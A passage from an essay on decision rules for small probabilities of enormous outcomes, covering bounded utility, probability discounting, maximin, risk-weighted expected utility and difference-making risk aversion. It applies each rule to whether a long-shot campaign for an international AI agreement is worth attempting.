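An agent can maximize expected utility and still refuse the mugger if its utility has an upper limit. If the best possible future is worth at most a million wallets to the agent, it should not give up its wallet for a less than one-in-a-million chance of that future.

The drawback of a ceiling on utility is that distant events begin to affect present choices. Suppose a world with n billion happy lives, past and future, has a utility of n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 without reaching it. An agent can add one billion lives for certain or take an even chance of adding four billion. If there are no other lives, the certain option has the higher expected utility, 0.50 against 0.40. If ten billion people have already lived happily, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 0.921 against 0.917. Wilkinson objects that a decision about the future then depends on how well people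 lived in ancient Egypt, which the agent can't affect.

A ceiling on utility doesn't rule out every long shot either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report an equally happy past. Since that world's utility is already close to the ceiling, helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. Its citizens might do better to choose an action that helps only a few people, and helps them only if a conspiracy theory about a horrible hidden past is true.

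For most decisions about treaties, a ceiling changes little, because the argument for trying doesn't require an astronomical V. The government in the earlier example restrained its companies at a cost of $20,000 per citizen. To justify this, it needed a 2.5% chance of success when it counted only people now alive.

### Ignoring small chances

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero before calculating expected utility, whatever is at stake. He argues that people who maximise expected utility in cases like the mugging will very probably end up poor and gain nothing. He calls the practice Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. The naturalist Buffon later set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly a 56-year-old's chance of dying on a given day, because he thought most people ignored that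 risk.

The simplest version of the rule fails when every outcome is unlikely. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a whole number of dollars chosen at random between −1 and some large number. If the top prize is $20,000, each result has a 1 in 20,002 chance, so someone using Buffon's threshold would ignore them all. Yet the game pays almost $10,000 on average, and the player can lose at most a dollar.

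Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties. This handles the dollar game well, but the ranking of options still changes abruptly at the threshold, where a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a very slightly larger chance of creating one.

Suppose a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Together they have the 63% chance calculated earlier. If each of them ignores their own chance because it is below Buffon's threshold, none of them acts, and the 63% chance is lost. Gregory Lewis gives the example of crossing a road without looking, which he estimates carries about an eight-in-a-million risk of serious injury. That risk is also below the threshold, but someone who took it once a day for 80 years would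 have about a 21% chance of being seriously injured.

Applying the threshold to the whole group or the whole lifetime is an obvious remedy, but it makes the answer depend on how one draws the boundaries. The earlier campaign for an AI agreement passes Buffon's test because it reduced the probability of catastrophe by six in 10,000, but the contribution of each of its 1,000 volunteers, a reduction of six in ten million, does not.

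Tail discounting avoids this problem because it applies to the probabilities of outcomes rather than to the difference one person makes. If survival has a 25% chance and catastrophe 75%, neither is unlikely enough to be ignored, so a volunteer who raises the chance of survival by one in a million still counts. Extinction may also not be discounted even when its probability is small. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities in this way would not ignore extinction. She also estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000.

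But the same feature also makes tail discounting vulnerable to the mugger. In the story of God's coin, heaven and hell each have a 50% chance, so neither is an extreme, and an agent who uses tail discounting should count the stranger's one-in-a-bajillion influence over the result. A threshold on outcomes therefore preserves the volunteers' reason to act, but it also leaves the agent with a reason to hand over the wallet. A threshold on differences removes both reasons.

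Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason to ignore some small chances, which is that our evidence is sometimes too coarse to support any particular tiny number. This draws a better line between chances to ignore and chances to count, because the volunteers could defend their one in a million by showing how a million efforts add up, while the stranger can't defend any number. Many political campaigns fall in between, and imprecise probabilities may describe the evidence about them better than either a small number or zero.

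### Avoiding disaster

Some rules for choosing under threat don't need precise probabilities. In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a disaster avoidance principle for nuclear deterrence. The United States could keep threatening to retaliate, which risked nuclear war, or disarm alone, which risked Soviet domination. Someone who looked only at the worst possible result of each policy would disarm, since nuclear war is worse than domination. Kavka recommended the policy less likely to end in either disaster. He thought this favoured deterrence, because domination after disarmament was more likely than war under deterrence.

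The principle applies when an agent can rank the probabilities and the outcomes but has no reliable numbers for them, and when the possible disasters are similarly bad. The second condition matters for AI. The state in Katzke and Futerman's example groups extinction with Chinese dominance, and someone who thinks extinction is far worse shouldn't do that.

Disaster avoidance is the same as the earlier comparison without the cost when applied to an attempt at coordination. Under this rule, the attempt is right if p(r0 − r1) is larger than (1 − p)(rF − r0), and an agent may be able to tell which is larger without measuring either. If failure is harmless, any chance of success is enough to justify the attempt. Ignoring the cost is reasonable for a round of diplomacy, but it would also justify spending half the national income to lower the risk by one in a billion.

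Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, defended a stricter precautionary rule in 2006. It uses maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious for everyday decisions, since even leaving the house could result in death, so Gardiner applies it only under conditions he takes from John Rawls: the decision-makers have little reliable information about probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious act secures, and the alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes. He adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic, which excludes the outcome the mugger describes.

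These conditions could support a halt to AI development if the halt reliably secured an acceptable future. The condition that people care little about the gains from AI is disputed, since Bostrom's argument for building AI depends on them caring a great deal. Maximin is much less help in deciding whether to seek a halt that probably won't happen. The worst outcome is catastrophe whether or not the agent tries, but a failed attempt also wastes resources. Strict maximin therefore counts slightly against trying, just as it would count against buying a fire extinguisher because it might not work.

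### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, lies between expected utility and maximin. It takes probabilities into account but lets an agent give extra weight to worse outcomes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates it with a birdwatcher named Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. At one reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 50 to 49, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the certain 49.

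In Buchak's theory, the value of an act is

Σ [r(P(at least as good as x)) − r(P(better than x))] × u(x),

where x runs over the outcomes, u is utility, and r is a function that describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is risk-averse. Sheila's even chance of 100 birds is then worth 0.5² × 100 = 25, so she goes to the first reserve. Some critics hold that only expected-utility maximisers are rational, which Buchak (2020), in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, disputes.

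When the only outcomes are survival, worth V, and catastrophe, worth 0, the formula reduces to r(s) × V, where s is the chance of survival. Under expected utility, raising that chance by three percentage points is worth 0.03V, whatever the starting chance. With r(p) = p², raising it from 0.90 to 0.93 is worth 0.055V, but raising it from 0.25 to 0.28 is worth only 0.016V.

So this kind of risk aversion weakens the case for acting when catastrophe is almost certain without action. An agreement is insurance for an agent who expects to survive, but it is a gamble for one who expects catastrophe, and risk-averse people dislike giving something up for a gamble. The table gives the break-even chance of success under both rules when the attempt uses up 1% of V and failure does no further harm.

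| Default risk | Residual risk | p* under expected utility | p* with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| 75% | 15% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| 98% | 93% | 20% | None is high enough |

People who appeal to caution in support of a treaty usually have in mind something like the first row. Many of the strongest advocates of a treaty have beliefs closer to the last row, where this kind of caution counts against their position. If the cost is negligible, though, risk aversion makes no difference. Because r always rises with the chance of survival, the agent should choose whichever act makes survival more likely, as under expected utility.

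### Could caution favour extinction?

That result assumes that catastrophe is the worst that can happen. Pettigrew adds a future worse than extinction and gets a disturbing conclusion.

In his model, a long happy future is worth 10¹⁹ units and has a 1 in 100,000 chance, while a long miserable one is worth −10¹⁹ and has a 1 in 10 million chance. Extinction within a century has a 1% chance, and a middling future accounts for nearly all the rest. A donor can lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which raises the chances of the other futures in proportion. Under expected utility, this reduction is worth about a billion units, since the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

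Now let r(p) = p¹·⁵, a moderate risk aversion that makes an even chance of 100 birds worth about 35 certain ones. The happy future's weight falls to about 1 in 32 million, and the miserable future's rises to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so the donor should prefer to make extinction more likely.

Pettigrew argues that this might apply even to people who aren't risk-averse. He imagines a lead hiker deciding whether a roped party should continue up a dangerous slope. Five of the eight hikers would accept the risk and three would not. He thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that people choosing for others should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. He doesn't endorse hastening extinction and remains agnostic himself, but he expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the theory of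 value he started from.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reject each step. They suggest that a duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent would explain the intuition about the hiker more naturally, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. Other people's attitudes to risk are also hard to take into account when a decision affects who will exist. In their example, a parent can have a child now, who would face a risky life and grow up cautious, or a different child later, who would have a safe life and grow up bold. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk implies that the parent should have had the other one.

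Their most practical objection is that someone who fears a miserable future should work to prevent tyranny and other lasting cruelty. Moving probability from a miserable future to a happy one is better than moving it to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also argue that any realistic attempt to hasten extinction would involve violence and probably make a long miserable future more likely.

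Pettigrew's result depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, much as the mugger's offer does. An agent who ignored chances below 1 in 10,000 would disregard both the long happy future and the long miserable one, and would again favor preventing extinction. A cautious agent should also want to prevent extinction given the less extreme numbers in the earlier example, which had a 10% chance of extinction, a 1% chance of a tyranny worth −5 and an 89% chance of a good future worth 1. If an agreement cuts the chance of extinction to 2% and raises the other two chances in proportion, the risk-weighted value with r(p) = p² rises from 0.69 to 0.83.

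### Wanting to make a difference

Many people who hesitate over a campaign that is unlikely to succeed are worried about wasting their lives. They are risk-averse about the difference they make rather than about how the world turns out.

With Plan A's illustrative risks and a 5% chance of success, the attempt raises the chance of survival from 25% to 28%, so it has a 3% chance of making the difference. Three agents could value the attempt in three ways, before subtracting the 0.01V lost by making it.

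| Agent | Calculation | Value of the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility | 0.28 − 0.25 | 0.030V |
| Risk-averse about the world | 0.28² − 0.25² | 0.016V |
| Risk-averse about making a difference | 0.03² | 0.0009V |

Only the last agent should refuse. Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argued in 2022 that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, since a benevolent person wants the world to go well, no matter who brings that about.

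Suppose a village's harvest is equally likely to be 100 or 0. One act would add 10 either way, for a harvest of 110 or 10. A second act would swap the two outcomes and add 11, so the harvest would be 11 where it would have been 100, and 111 where it would have been 0. The second act is better for the village, which would have an even chance of 111 or 11 instead of 110 or 10. But the difference it makes is either +111 or −89, and a person averse to risk in the difference they make would choose the first act, which always adds 10.

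Groups of such people can also do badly. Suppose 1,000 donors can each either save one life for certain or take an independent 2% chance of saving 100. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 0.02² × 100 = 0.04 lives to each donor, so they all choose to save one life for certain, and 1,000 people are saved. If they had all gambled, they would have saved 2,000 on average, with a more than 99% chance of saving at least 1,000. Beckstead and Thomas note that the objections to this attitude extend to every timid theory on which only the difference an agent makes matters.

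People who want their lives to matter may understandably choose work that is more likely to succeed, and nobody is obliged to spend all their time on a long shot. But that is a poor reason for a government or a large foundation to avoid long shots, because it can back many attempts and isn't risking a single life's work on one of them.

### Where the rules agree

The table applies these rules to three attempts with a default risk of 75% and a residual risk of 15%. In the last column, a failed attempt adds four percentage points to the risk, so making the attempt raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 75% to 75.8%.

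| Rule | 5% chance, free and harmless | 5% chance, costs 1% of V | 5% chance, costs 1% of V, failure adds 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with or without a ceiling | Attempt | Attempt | Don't |
| Ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000 | Attempt | Attempt | Don't |
| Disaster avoidance | Attempt | Attempt | Don't |
| Strict maximin | Indifferent | Don't | Don't |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | Attempt | Attempt | Don't |
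| Risk-averse about making a difference | Attempt | Don't | Don't |

No rule counts against an attempt that requires no sacrifice and can't do harm, however unlikely it is to succeed. At worst, an agent is indifferent, as under strict maximin or a rule that ignores chances of success below a threshold. No rule favours an attempt that raises the overall risk of catastrophe and brings no other benefit. Both conclusions assume that success wouldn't increase the chance of a future worse than extinction.

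The rules give different results for attempts that cost something and will probably fail, as most real attempts do. Strict maximin and the wish to make a difference both count against the attempt in the middle column, but strict maximin would also rule out fire extinguishers, and the wish to make a difference is more about the agent than the world. The remaining rules favor the attempt, some more strongly than others. It is worth making at a cost of up to 3% of V under expected utility, but only up to 1.6% for the risk-weighted agent.
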